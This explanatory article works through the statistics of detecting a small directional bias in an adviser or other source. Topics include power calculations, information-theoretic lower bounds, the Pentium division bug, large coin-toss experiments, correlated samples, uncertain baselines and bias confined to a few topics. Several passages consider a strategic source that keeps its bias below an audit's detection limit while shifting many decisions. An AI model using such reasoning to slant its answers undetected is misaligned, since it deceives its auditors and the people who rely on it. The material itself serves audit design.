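# Detecting small directional bias: the samples needed, and sources that stay below the detection limit

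## Directional bias, random variation and outright error

Directional bias is the tendency of a source of answers to favour one side of a question more often than an unbiased source would. The source may be a human adviser, a textbook, a measuring instrument or a computer program. A slight bias can matter because many decisions may rely on the same source, and the effects add up even when the bias is too weak to notice in any one decision. It is also hard to detect because each answer may look reasonable by itself. The only evidence is how often the answers fall on each side, which chance also affects.

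In the simplest example, an adviser hears a long series of cases and recommends either option A or option B in each. Suppose an unbiased adviser would recommend each option half the time. This unbiased rate is the baseline. A biased adviser recommends A with probability 1/2 + ε, where ε (epsilon) is the directional bias. If ε = 0.01, or one percentage point, the adviser recommends A 51% of the time over a long run.

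The baseline need not be one half. If A is the better option in 60% of the cases, an adviser who recommends it 60% of the time has no bias. An auditor examines a sample of the answers and decides whether to call the source biased. An auditor who assumed a baseline of one half would wrongly report ten percentage points of bias here. To avoid this error, the example assumes that the auditor knows the baseline exactly.

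### What 54 recommendations out of 100 show

Suppose the auditor counts 54 recommendations of A in 100 answers, four more than the baseline predicts. An unbiased adviser's recommendations behave here like tosses of a fair coin, and 100 tosses seldom give exactly 50 heads. The usual measure of this scatter is the standard deviation. An answer that recommends A with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 1/4 when p is one half. The variances of independent answers add up, so the count of A recommendations in 100 answers has a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5, the square root of 25.

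A tally of 54 out of 100 is therefore only 0.8 standard deviations above 50. By an exact binomial calculation, an unbiased adviser has a 24% chance of a tally of 54 or more, and a 48% chance of missing 50 by at least four in either direction.

An auditor can also compare how probable the tally is with a biased adviser and with an unbiased one. An adviser with a one-point bias recommends A with probability 0.51, and an unbiased adviser does so with probability 0.50, so each recommendation of A multiplies the odds of a one-point bias by 1.02. Each recommendation of B multiplies them by 0.98. Together, the 54 recommendations of A and 46 of B multiply the odds by about 1.15. An auditor who started at even odds would end up only about 53% confident that the adviser had the one-point bias. A four-point bias fits the tally best, but even that makes the tally only 1.4 times as probable as no bias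 does.

The same tally does not show that the adviser is unbiased either. The usual 95% confidence interval around 54% runs from about 44% to 64%, so the data are compatible with a lean of 14 points towards A or 6 points towards B.

### False alarms, power and the minimum detectable bias

The auditor needs a test, a rule fixed in advance for which tallies count as proof of bias. The test's false-alarm rate (α) is the probability that it identifies an unbiased source as biased, and its power is the probability that it detects a bias of a stated size. Requiring a more lopsided tally lowers the false-alarm rate, but it also lowers power if the number of answers stays the same. J-PAL's *Research Resources*, a guide from a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, gives the usual conventions as a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%.

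Under the 5% convention, an auditor with 100 answers calls the adviser biased if it recommends A 60 or more times, or 40 or fewer. These limits come from the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about 5% of which lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from its centre. Here the centre is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so the cut-offs lie 9.8 above and below 50. Because tallies are whole numbers, the rule's exact false-alarm rate is 5.7%. Moving the limits to 61 and 39 lowers it to 3.5%.

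If the adviser has a bias of one point, the tallies scatter around 51 instead of 50, with practically the same standard deviation. The rule with limits at 60 and 40 then detects the bias just over 6% of the time, but it also flags an unbiased adviser 5.7% of the time. The auditor would do almost as well by ignoring the answers and flagging one adviser in seventeen at random. A report that "100 answers showed no significant bias" therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a bias of this size exists.

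A sample of 100 answers can detect only a much larger bias. In *Minimum Detectable Effects*, a paper on evaluating social programmes, Bloom (1995) defined an experiment's minimum detectable effect as the smallest effect that, if real, has a stated chance of producing a statistically significant estimate. For the adviser, the minimum detectable bias is likewise the smallest bias that a given sample and test detect with a stated power, which is 80% here unless another figure is given.

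Bloom's method adds two distances, both measured in standard errors. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate from sample to sample, which is 5 percentage points for the share of A in 100 answers. The first distance is from zero to the threshold of significance, and is 1.96 standard errors for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which looks for a lean in either direction. The second is from the threshold to the true effect, and must be 0.84 standard errors if 80% of the estimates are to clear the threshold. The minimum detectable bias is therefore 2.8 standard errors, or about 14 points with 100 answers. The adviser would have to recommend A in 64% of cases for the auditor to have an 80% chance of noticing.

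A one-sided test, which looks only for a lean towards A, can detect a slightly smaller lean. Bloom gives its multiple as 2.49, which lowers the limit to about 12.5 points. He recommended one-sided tests for programme evaluations because the decision depends on whether the programme had its intended effect. An auditor can use the same argument if they know which side the adviser would want to favour. Otherwise they need the two-sided test, which the sample sizes below assume.

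The chance of detecting a bias rises gradually with its size, so a source below the minimum detectable bias may still be detected and one above it may be missed. *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant*, from MDRC, an American organisation that evaluates social programmes, explains that in experiments any estimate more than 1.96 standard errors from zero is significant, although the minimum detectable effect is larger than that. In the example, a test with 100 answers misses an adviser with a ten-point bias a little less than half the time, and one with a 14-point bias about one time in five.

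### One wrong sum is enough

An outright error is a single answer that can be checked and shown to be wrong by itself. For example, one answer of 2 + 2 = 5 is enough to show that a calculator is faulty, because a calculator that always works has zero probability of giving it. One recommendation of A, by contrast, changes the odds by 2%.

The best-known real case is the 1994 division fault in Intel's Pentium processor. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up reciprocals of large prime numbers when his results stopped agreeing. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), he found that three Pentium computers gave the wrong answer for 1/824633702441, while his older machines gave the right one. Tim Coe, a chip designer at another company, worked out from published examples how the fault must arise and predicted a case with a worse error. MathWorks'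 *Pentium Division Bug Revisited* gives the Pentium's answer for that case, 4195835/3145727, as 1.33373906 and the true value as 1.33382044. Anyone could confirm the error by multiplying the quotient by the divisor, which should return the original number but was off by 256 on the Pentium.

Once Nicely saw two incompatible values for the same quotient, it was certain that something had failed. It took him from June to late October to be sure that the chip was to blame, because he first suspected his own programs, then the compiler and operating system, then the motherboard.

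When both options are defensible, a single recommendation cannot show that an adviser is biased. An unbiased adviser would also recommend A half the time, so an auditor who objects has only a different opinion. Similarly, no single statement reveals the slant of a textbook if every statement is accurate and the slant lies in which facts the author chose to include. In a discussion beneath the essay *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, about which outside tools a careful reasoner (in that case an AI system) could safely adopt, one participant argued that it could use a program for solving logical puzzles because it could verify each solution. For a textbook on relativity, the corresponding check was that the book contained nothing able to "manipulate or bias" the reader's conclusions. That check is much harder because the reader can verify a solution in one step but would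 have to judge the book as a whole.

Verified answers can still be biased when a question has several correct ones. If a logical puzzle has a thousand valid solutions, a program can return the same favoured kind every time and pass every check. Outright errors are easy to find only because the auditor has a right answer to compare them with.

### How many checks it takes to meet an error

One wrong sum is proof, but the auditor still has to come across it. Let q be the error rate, the probability that a randomly chosen answer is wrong, and let the auditor check n answers independently. Each check passes without incident with probability 1 − q, so all n pass with probability (1 − q)^n. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, that probability must be no more than 0.05:

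(1 − q)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q).

The numerator is −2.996. For small q, the denominator is very nearly −q, so the auditor needs about 3/q checks. An error rate of 1% requires 299 checks by the exact formula and 300 by the approximation. The exact number is 29 at an error rate of 10% and 2,995 at 0.1%.

Medical statisticians use the same equation in reverse. If n patients take a drug and none suffers a given side effect, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of that effect runs from zero to 3/n. This is called the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 3 applies only to the 95% level; *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other levels. For a 99% chance of finding at least one error, the numerator becomes 4.6, and detecting a 1% error rate takes 459 checks.

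The rule has two conditions, and real audits can fail to meet either of them. One is that the check must detect an error when one is present. For this reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero detected events do not show a treatment to be harmless, and advises reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If the auditor's check misses half of all errors, the rate of detectable errors is q/2, and the auditor needs 600 checks instead of 300.

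The auditor must also draw the answers at random from the questions that matter, because an error rate depends on the questions as well as the machine. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) puts the Pentium's division fault at one error in 9 billion random double-precision divisions, or one in 75 minutes of continuous dividing. Microprocessor Report (1994) gives Intel's own figure as practically the same and adds that it agreed with more than a trillion test cases. By the 3/q rule, a 95% chance of seeing at least one error takes about 27 billion random divisions, which is under four hours of machine time at Pratt's pace if the auditor has a source of correct answers to check against. Pratt also divided small whole numbers after subtracting one millionth from each. About one in 400 of those divisions had an error of at least one part in a million, so about 1,200 checks would give the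 same 95% chance of seeing one.

### 299 checks against 32,500 answers

If 1% of answers are wrong, the auditor needs 299 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one outright error. Detecting a one-point directional bias with 95% power, in a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes roughly 32,500 answers, a figure that the next section derives. In a sample of that size, the bias adds 325 recommendations of A on average, and the standard deviation is about 90, so the excess is large enough to distinguish from chance.

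The comparison is fairer than it may look, because in both cases one answer in a hundred has gone wrong. An adviser with a one-point bias behaves exactly like an unbiased adviser after someone has changed 1% of the answers from B to A. If each altered answer carried a mark, the auditor would find one within 299 checks. The altered answers look like every other recommendation of A, and for want of the mark the auditor needs over a hundred times as many. (Where it is possible to check answers against a known truth, an auditor can win back part of the difference, as a later section explains.)

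An audit of 32,500 answers would have a 95% chance of catching at least one error from a calculator that is wrong about once in 11,000 sums. An audit of 299 answers has the same chance of catching an error if 1% of answers are wrong, but it has a 95% chance of detecting a directional bias only if the bias is about ten percentage points or more.

The auditor's sample is also rarely the whole of what the source affects. Let N be the number of decisions that rely on the adviser, audited or not. The expected number of decisions moved to the favoured side, called the aggregate shift, is ε times N. For a one-point bias over a million decisions, it is 10,000. If the bias arose by accident, its size does not depend on what auditors can detect. A strategic source, however, wants to favour one side and chooses its bias knowing that an auditor may examine its answers. Few sources may be strategic, but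 an auditor who cannot rule this out has to plan for it. The auditor therefore needs to work out how large a sample it takes to detect a bias of a given size, and how many decisions a source could shift while keeping its bias too small for the audit to detect.

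## Why the sample grows with the inverse square of the bias

A longer audit helps only because the excess of A recommendations grows faster than the chance variation. With a one-point bias, 100 answers contain one extra recommendation of A on average, with a standard deviation of 5. In 10,000 answers, the average excess is 100 and the standard deviation is 50. The excess has grown a hundredfold and the standard deviation only tenfold, so the excess has risen from a fifth of a standard deviation to two standard deviations.

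### From the excess to the sample size

In general, a bias of ε adds εn recommendations of A to the expected tally of n answers. The variance of 1/4 per answer gives the tally a standard deviation of √n/2. Dividing the excess by the standard deviation gives the strength of the signal in standard errors:

εn ÷ (√n/2) = 2ε√n.

The signal must equal the sum of Bloom's two distances: z(α/2), which is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z(power), which is 0.84 for 80% power. The auditor therefore needs

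2ε√n = z(α/2) + z(power),

and solving for n gives

n = [z(α/2) + z(power)]² / (4ε²) ≈ 2.80² / (4ε²) ≈ 1.96/ε².

The constant 1.96 is 2.80² divided by 4. It matches the 1.96 of the significance threshold only by coincidence.

| Bias | Share of A | Answers needed | Expected excess of A | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 60% | 196 | 20 | 7 |
| 5 points | 55% | 785 | 39 | 14 |
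| 1 point | 51% | about 19,600 | 196 | 70 |
| 0.1 point | 50.1% | about 1.96 million | 1,960 | 700 |

In every row the excess is 2.8 times the standard deviation. The formula assumes that a biased adviser's answers have the same variance as an unbiased adviser's. Their variance is slightly lower, but even at a bias of ten points, correcting for this only reduces the requirement from 196 answers to 194. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent and the baseline is known, which is often untrue in real audits.

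An auditor who reads one answer a minute for eight hours a day would need less than two days to detect a five-point bias. A one-point bias would take 41 working days, and a 0.1-point bias would take about 16 years.

Solving the same equation for ε gives the minimum detectable bias:

ε = 2.80 / (2√n) ≈ 1.4/√n.

With 100 answers, the detection limit is the 14 points found earlier. It falls to 1.4 points with 10,000 answers and to 0.14 points with a million. Each further answer lowers the limit less than the one before. Halving the limit from 14 points to 7 takes 300 more answers, and halving it again takes another 1,200.

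### Stricter error rates change only the constant

The false-alarm rate and the power enter the formula through the two z-values, which do not depend on the bias. An auditor who wants fewer mistakes needs a constant larger than 1.96, but still divides it by ε².

| False-alarm rate (two-sided) | Power | Constant | Answers for a one-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.96 | 9,600 |
| 5% | 80% | 1.96 | 19,600 |
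| 5% | 95% | 3.25 | 32,500 |
| 1% | 80% | 2.92 | 29,200 |
| 1% | 95% | 4.45 | 44,500 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 7.89 | 78,900 |

The figure of 32,500 answers in the earlier comparison with a faulty calculator comes from the third row. If the auditor knows which side the adviser would favour, a one-sided test at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power has a constant of 1.55 and needs about 15,500 answers.

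Making a test more reliable takes fewer extra samples than making it more sensitive. From the second row to the last, false alarms become fifty times rarer and misses twenty times rarer, while the sample grows about fourfold. At fixed error rates, the same fourfold increase would only lower the minimum detectable bias from one point to half a point.

### Why a cleverer test cannot escape the square

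If the answers are independent and equally biased, no method can avoid the inverse-square growth in sample size, even if the auditor goes beyond counting and studies the order of the answers, looks for long runs of A, or trains a computer model to find patterns. The proof sets a lower limit on the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate (one minus the power). In *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds*, Rogers (2018) applies such a limit to "every hypothesis test" that uses n samples.

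Any test amounts to a list of answer sequences that lead the auditor to accuse the adviser. (A test that also uses random draws is a mixture of such lists and cannot beat the best of them.) The false-alarm rate is the chance that an unbiased adviser produces a listed sequence, and the power is the chance that a biased one does. A good list makes the power much larger than the false-alarm rate, so the auditor needs to know how large the gap can be.

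The answer is the total variation distance. For two probability distributions P and Q, it is half the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. For a single recommendation, the biased and unbiased advisers differ by ε on A and by ε on B, so the distance is ε. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of outcomes, and the auditor's list is such a set. The power can therefore exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the two advisers' sequences, which means that

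false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV.

The best test reaches equality. It classifies the adviser as biased whenever the observed sequence is more probable from a biased source than from an unbiased one. This result is called Le Cam's identity.

The distance for n answers grows much more slowly than nε, the upper limit found by adding up the single-answer distances. That limit alone doesn't rule out exposing a one-point bias with 100 answers. A different measure shows the slower growth.

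### How much evidence one answer provides

Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence per observation that separates one distribution from another, in log-likelihood units. To calculate it, take the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's two probabilities and average it over the outcomes of the first distribution:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)].

In the running example, the logarithms of the odds factors 1.02 and 0.98 are 0.0198 for A and −0.0202 for B. The biased adviser gives A 51% of the time and B 49% of the time, so the average gain per answer is 0.51 × 0.0198 − 0.49 × 0.0202, or about 0.0002. For a small bias of any size, the calculation is

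D = (½ + ε) ln(1 + 2ε) + (½ − ε) ln(1 − 2ε) ≈ 2ε².

The square arises because a small bias weakens the evidence in two ways. Each answer shifts the log-odds by only about 2ε, and the answers that point towards bias outnumber the others by only 2ε of the total. The product is 4ε², which falls to about 2ε² because a recommendation of B counts slightly more against bias than a recommendation of A counts for it.

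Relative entropy adds up over independent answers because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its answers, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. *Applied Information Theory* (Mazumdar, 2016) shows this step for two variables, and repeating it extends the result to n. A sample of n answers therefore provides 2nε² of evidence on average. For a one-point bias, 100 answers provide 0.02, which multiplies the odds by a typical factor of 1.02. The 19,600 answers in the table provide 3.92, which multiplies them by a typical factor of 50.

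Pinsker's inequality converts relative entropy back into total variation distance. With natural logarithms it is

TV ≤ √(D/2).

Substituting 2nε² for D gives a distance of at most ε√n, and Le Cam's identity then gives

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − ε√n.

With a one-point bias and 100 answers, the two error rates must add up to at least 90%, so any test with 5% false alarms would miss the bias at least 85% of the time. With 2,500 answers, the sum is still at least 50%. The usual standard allows 5% false alarms and 20% misses, a sum of 25%, which requires ε√n to be at least 0.75. The sample must therefore contain at least 0.5625/ε² answers, or 5,625 for a one-point bias.

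The constant depends on how tight the inequalities are. Mazumdar proves the same inverse-square result with looser inequalities and finds that an average error below one quarter takes at least ln 2/(64ε²) coin tosses. For a one-point bias that is 108 tosses, while the tighter inequalities used here give 2,500. The looser bound is still valid, but it rules out fewer tests.

### Why outright errors escape it

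The argument also explains why an auditor needs so few checks to find a faulty calculator. If a perfect calculator is right with probability 1 and a faulty one with probability 1 − q, the relative entropy of the perfect calculator from the faulty one is −ln(1 − q), which is approximately q for small q. The evidence from each check is therefore proportional to the error rate itself, and the number of checks needed grows as 1/q. At an error rate of 1%, the relative entropy per check is about 0.01, fifty times that of an answer from an adviser with a one-point bias.

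Brody and Verbin's *The Coin Problem, and Pseudorandomness for Branching Programs* gives a similar example with two coins, one that lands heads once in n tosses and one that never does. A computer can tell them apart by storing only whether a head has come up.

For baselines between one half and either extreme, the sample still grows with the inverse square of the bias, but fewer answers are needed. The general formula replaces the variance of 1/4 with p(1 − p), where p is the baseline. If an unbiased adviser would recommend A in 90% of cases, detecting a one-percentage-point bias takes about 7,100 answers, compared with 19,600 at a baseline of one half.

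The same linear growth appears in a study of AI systems, *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026), which uses Le Cam's argument to examine whether an audit can distinguish a model that reads the details of a price chart from one that only extends the past trend. In real markets the details and the trend nearly always point the same way. Wang constructed a case in which they differ in only a small fraction of charts, and proved that an audit of m charts has a worst-case error of at least ½(1 − m × that fraction). If the fraction is 1%, this lower bound falls to zero at 100 charts. The bound for a one-point bias falls to zero only at 10,000 answers, because a single recommendation of A cannot reveal the bias, whereas a single chart in which the details and the trend differ can reveal which model is being audited.

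### What the lower bound and the power formula each guarantee

For a one-point bias, the lower bound shows that no test can meet the usual standard with fewer than 5,625 answers, and the power formula shows that counting succeeds with 19,600. A better test might need fewer than 19,600, but the bound does not show that any test succeeds with 5,625. The required sample is therefore some constant divided by ε², and the constant lies between 0.56 and 1.96.

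Most of that gap comes from slack in the proof rather than room for a better test. The probability of a sequence depends only on how many times each option appears. A sequence is 1.02^a × 0.98^b times as likely under a one-point bias towards A as under no bias, where a and b are the numbers of recommendations for A and B. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the most powerful test between two fully specified hypotheses uses a cutoff on this kind of ratio. Here the ratio rises with the tally of A, so the most powerful test reports a bias when that tally is high enough. The one-sided count, which needs 15,500 answers, is therefore the best available test for a lean towards A at a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The two-sided auditor needs another 4,100 answers because they do not know which way the adviser leans.

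Brody and Verbin find the same inverse-square growth in a related problem, where a coin is known to be biased and the task is to guess which way. The best strategy is to guess whichever side came up more often. They require a correct guess two times in three, which takes about 460 tosses for a bias of one percentage point and about 46,000 for a tenth of a point.

A test with too little memory to keep a full tally can need far more tosses than counting does. Brody and Verbin analyse programs that read each toss once and have a fixed amount of memory. The smallest bias ε that such a program can detect shrinks only as an inverse power of log n, where n is the number of tosses, so the required sample grows faster than any power of 1/ε.

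The bound 1 − ε√n has a weakness of its own. Once n reaches 1/ε², it only says that the error rates add up to at least zero. Rogers proves a version that remains useful for larger samples: the larger of the two error rates is at least ¼e^(−nD). If the auditor wants to keep both rates below δ, the sample must be at least

n ≥ ln(1/(8δ)) / D.

By this formula, detecting a one-point bias takes at least 12,600 answers with error rates of 1%, and at least 24,100 with error rates of 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the error rates adds about 11,500 answers to the minimum, while a tenfold reduction in the bias multiplies it by a hundred.

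Estimating the bias instead of testing for it does not help either. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, uses Le Cam's method to show that for every estimator of a coin's probability of heads, there is some coin for which the average squared error is at least a constant divided by n. The observed share of heads achieves this rate. If another estimator could estimate the adviser's true rate much more precisely, the auditor could use it to test for bias with fewer samples than the bound allows.

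### A bias of less than one point in 350,757 coin tosses

Coin tossing is a real example of a bias this small. In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery proposed that a tossed coin wobbles in the air and so spends slightly more time with its original upper side facing up. They predicted from high-speed recordings of the wobble that a coin would land with that side up about 51% of the time. Here "same side" corresponds to option A, and the baseline is one half.

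In *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction with 350,757 tosses. Forty-eight people tossed coins of 44 currencies and denominations, some in marathons of up to 12 hours. In each sequence of about 100 tosses, they chose the first starting side at random and began each later toss from the side the coin had just landed on. They caught the coins in their hands and filmed the sequences.

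The coins landed on the starting side 178,079 times, or 50.77% of the time, with a 95% Bayesian credible interval from 50.60% to 50.94% (the ordinary confidence interval is practically identical). That is about 2,700 more landings than half. The standard deviation is 296 landings, so the result is 9.1 standard deviations above half.

At a bias of 0.77 points, each toss provides 2ε² ≈ 0.00012 of relative entropy, which adds up to about 41.6 over the 350,757 tosses. That total would multiply the odds in favour of a bias by roughly 10^18. Bartoš and colleagues' simplest analysis multiplied them by 1.76 × 10^17. Their factor is lower because they tested a range of biases centred on 51%, not the single value that fits best.

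The power formula gives 1.96/0.0077², or about 33,100 tosses, for an 80% chance of detecting a bias of this size. That is less than a tenth of what the team collected. The requirement ranges from 22,000 to 55,000 tosses across the interval. The Le Cam bound implies that any test meeting the same standard needs at least about 9,500 tosses. A team that relied on the prediction of 51% would have planned for 19,600 tosses and had only a 58% chance of detecting the smaller bias that was found.

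Su, in *Are Coins Fair?*, gives a much higher figure of about 250,000 trials to distinguish 51% from 50% "with any confidence". With that many tosses, a one-point bias is ten standard errors from the baseline, far more than detection requires. A large sample is still useful for measuring the size of the bias. With 33,100 tosses, the 95% interval would extend about 0.54 points on either side of the estimate, so a bias of 0.77 points would be distinguishable from zero, but its size would be uncertain by more than half. With 350,757 tosses, the margin is 0.17 points.

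Bartoš and colleagues also report smaller experiments, which gave the mixed results that the formula predicts. Janet Larwood and Priscilla Ku each tossed a coin 20,000 times, Larwood always starting with heads up and Ku with tails up. In an informal experiment, A. McGaw collected ten tosses from each of 820 people.

| Experiment | Tosses | Same side | Minimum detectable bias | Excess in standard errors |
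|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larwood | 20,000 | 51.16% | 0.99 points | 3.3 |
| Ku | 20,000 | 50.07% | 0.99 points | 0.2 |
| McGaw | 8,200 | 50.87% | 1.55 points | 1.6 |
| Bartoš and colleagues | 350,757 | 50.77% | 0.24 points | 9.1 |

If the true bias was 0.77 points, each run of 20,000 tosses had about a 59% chance of a significant result. The most likely outcome for two such runs was that one would be significant and the other would not, which is what happened. Larwood may also have had a stronger wobble than Ku, since their results differ by 2.2 standard errors. McGaw's share is close to the large experiment's, but 8,200 tosses were too few to distinguish it from chance.

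A large sample does not help if the auditor fails to record what the bias depends on. Karl Pearson tossed a coin 24,000 times in the nineteenth century, but Bartoš and colleagues could not use his results because he had not recorded which side started up. In their own 350,757 tosses, heads came up 50.01% of the time, so an auditor who counted only heads would have missed the bias. The starting side varied, so the bias favoured heads about as often as tails.

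The interval from 50.60% to 50.94% comes from treating every toss as an independent draw with the same bias, but people evidently differ in how much they wobble the coin. One person's coins landed on the starting side 60% of the time and another's 49%. When Bartoš and colleagues allowed for such differences, using the same number of tosses, the estimate rose to 50.98% and the interval became nearly three times as wide, from 50.50% to 51.47%. The Bayes factor for an overall bias fell from about 10^17 to 2,359.

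## What makes real audits need larger samples

The figure of 19,600 answers for a one-point bias applies when the answers are independent, the baseline is known, the auditor knows what kind of lean to look for, the bias is the same on every topic, and the auditor tests only once, at the end. If any of these conditions fails, the auditor usually needs more answers, but an uncertain baseline can hide a bias at any sample size.

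### 8,387 measurements that count as 870

If an auditor asks about the same topic in twenty slightly different wordings, the adviser's recommendations will tend to agree, so each further answer on that topic adds less information than an answer on a new topic.

Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between two answers on the same topic, and let the auditor collect m answers per topic. The variance of a topic's tally is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and each covariance is ρ times a variance. The total is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent answers. This factor is the design effect, and dividing by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would carry as much information:

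effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With 20 answers per topic and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the auditor needs about 38,200 answers to detect a one-point bias.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a language model's earlier verdicts in a conversation shift its next one. Twelve models judged 63 test items, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use or a meal was healthy. Each measurement compared how often a model gave a certain verdict in ten runs after a history of earlier verdicts with how often it did so in fresh conversations. About 84,000 responses produced 8,387 measurements, or about 133 per item. Measurements of the same item had a correlation of 0.066, so the design effect was 1 + 132 × 0.066, or about 9.7. The 8,387 measurements were therefore equivalent to only about 870 independent ones.

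Temkit's average effect was 0.17 standard deviations. Temkit states that 870 measurements can detect an effect of about 0.10 with 80% power, even after correcting for 22 tests. The usual formula gives 0.10 without that correction and 0.13 with it, so 0.17 is above the limit either way. Temkit also resampled whole items to get a confidence interval, which was a little under twice as wide as independent measurements would give. The design effect predicts three times as wide, so 870 may be too pessimistic.

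More questions about the same items would hardly have helped. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of topics divided by ρ, which is 63/0.066, or about 955. If an adviser's recommendations on 63 topics had the same correlation, the minimum detectable bias could never fall below about 4.5 points. New topics would lower it. (This limit applies when the 63 topics stand for a wider range of questions. An auditor who cared only about those 63 could keep asking until the remaining noise averaged out.)

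### An uncertain baseline sets a floor

Suppose experts disagree about how often a fair adviser would recommend A, and the auditor can only put the fair rate between 49% and 51%. A very long audit then finds that the adviser recommends A 50.8% of the time. The adviser is biased toward A by 0.8 points if the fair rate is 50%, but unbiased if it is 50.8%.

Both advisers produce every possible sequence of answers with the same probability, so the total variation distance between them is zero for any n. No test can distinguish the advisers better than guessing, however many answers it uses.

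An auditor may know the baseline only to within b on either side of an estimate. If the estimate is right, no sample can reveal a bias smaller than b. If the estimate is off, the smallest detectable bias can be larger or smaller than b. For example, take an estimate of 50% and a b of one point. If the fair rate is really 49%, an adviser can favour A by up to two points (2b) and stay inside the range, but if it is 51%, a large enough sample will reveal any lean towards A.

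Biases just above the floor are expensive to detect, because only the part that sticks out of the range counts as evidence. When the estimate is right, the sample needed is about

n = 1.55/(ε − b)²,

where 1.55 is the one-sided constant, since the test concerns only one edge of the range. A two-point bias takes 4,900 answers with a known baseline. It takes 15,500 if b is one point and 62,000 if b is 1.5 points. At two points, no number is enough.

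More data can, by contrast, reduce sampling error in the baseline. An auditor who estimates the baseline from a reference adviser's answers, using equal samples from both advisers, needs 39,200 answers from each to detect a one-point difference. The total of 78,400 is four times the number needed when the baseline is known. But the comparison shows only that the two advisers differ. If the auditor cannot be sure that the reference adviser is unbiased, that uncertainty again limits how small a bias the audit can detect, however large the samples.

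A neutral baseline for a model's verdict could be its answer in a fresh conversation or its answer after a history of half "yes" and half "no". In Temkit's study, the two differed by about ten points on average. (Temkit describes this as a shift towards "no", but under the study's own scoring formula the negative score means a shift towards "yes".) If the neutral rate could lie anywhere between the two, b is five points.

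### Searching in a thousand directions

So far the auditor has known that the adviser might favour A or B. In practice the options may differ in price, maker, country of origin and many other features, and the adviser might be biased on any of these features. Each one is a possible direction of bias and needs its own tally.

An auditor who tests an unbiased adviser for bias in 1,000 directions, each at the 5% level, would expect 50 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction limits false alarms by dividing the permitted rate by the number of tests. For 1,000 tests, the rate for each falls to 0.005%, and the threshold rises from 1.96 to 4.06 standard errors.

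| Candidate directions | Threshold in standard errors | Answers for a one-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 19,600 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 33,300 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 60,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.45 | 99,000 |

Testing a thousand directions therefore only triples the sample needed, and testing a million raises it fivefold, because the tails of the normal distribution thin out so quickly that a small rise in the threshold removes most false alarms. This holds if every answer can count towards every tally. If each direction needs its own questions, the auditor must collect 60,000 answers for each of the thousand directions. The correction also multiplies with the design effect, so with 20 correlated answers per topic, as in the earlier example, 60,000 becomes 117,000.

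Some biases could take too many forms to list. Suppose an adviser picks one of c products, and an unbiased adviser would pick each equally often. A biased adviser could favour any combination of products at the expense of the rest. Paninski's *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* defines the size of the departure, δ, as the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and equal shares. With two products, δ is twice the directional bias ε. Paninski's test counts coincidences, which are products that come up more than once. Any departure from equal shares makes coincidences more frequent, so the auditor doesn't need to guess which products the adviser favours.

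The sample must be of the order of √c/δ². Paninski also proves that no test can reliably detect every departure of size δ with fewer than √(c ln 5)/δ² answers. For c = 1 million products and δ = 0.1, that minimum is about 127,000 answers, while estimating every product's share would take well over a million. The proof uses a case where half the products gain 10% in popularity and the other half lose 10%. An auditor who knew which half had gained could treat the two halves as options A and B and detect the five-point bias with 785 answers.

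### Bias on a few topics

An adviser may be unbiased on most topics and biased on a few. If the bias is ε on a fraction f of the topics and zero elsewhere, the average bias is fε, and an auditor who counts all the answers together needs

n = 1.96/(fε)².

A ten-point bias on every topic takes 196 answers to detect. If the same bias affects only a tenth of the topics, it averages one point across all of them and takes 19,600 answers to detect. An auditor who knew which topics were affected could draw about 1,960 answers at random and analyze only the 196 or so on those topics. In general, when the bias is confined to a fraction f of topics, the required sample grows by a factor of 1/f if the auditor knows which topics are affected and 1/f² if not.

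Averaging across topics can also shrink a bias below the uncertainty in the baseline. A ten-point bias on 5% of topics averages half a point across all topics, which no pooled audit can detect if the baseline is uncertain by one point.

When bias is concentrated in a few topics, an auditor can detect it with fewer answers by tallying each topic separately. Suppose the adviser has a ten-point bias towards A on 40 topics out of 10,000. The average bias is 0.04 points, and a pooled count would need about 12 million answers to detect it. With 225 answers per topic, or 2.25 million in all, only two or three topics would land more than 3.5 standard errors above the baseline by chance. The biased topics raise that number to about 15. Any one of these might be a chance result, but so many together are very unlikely without bias.

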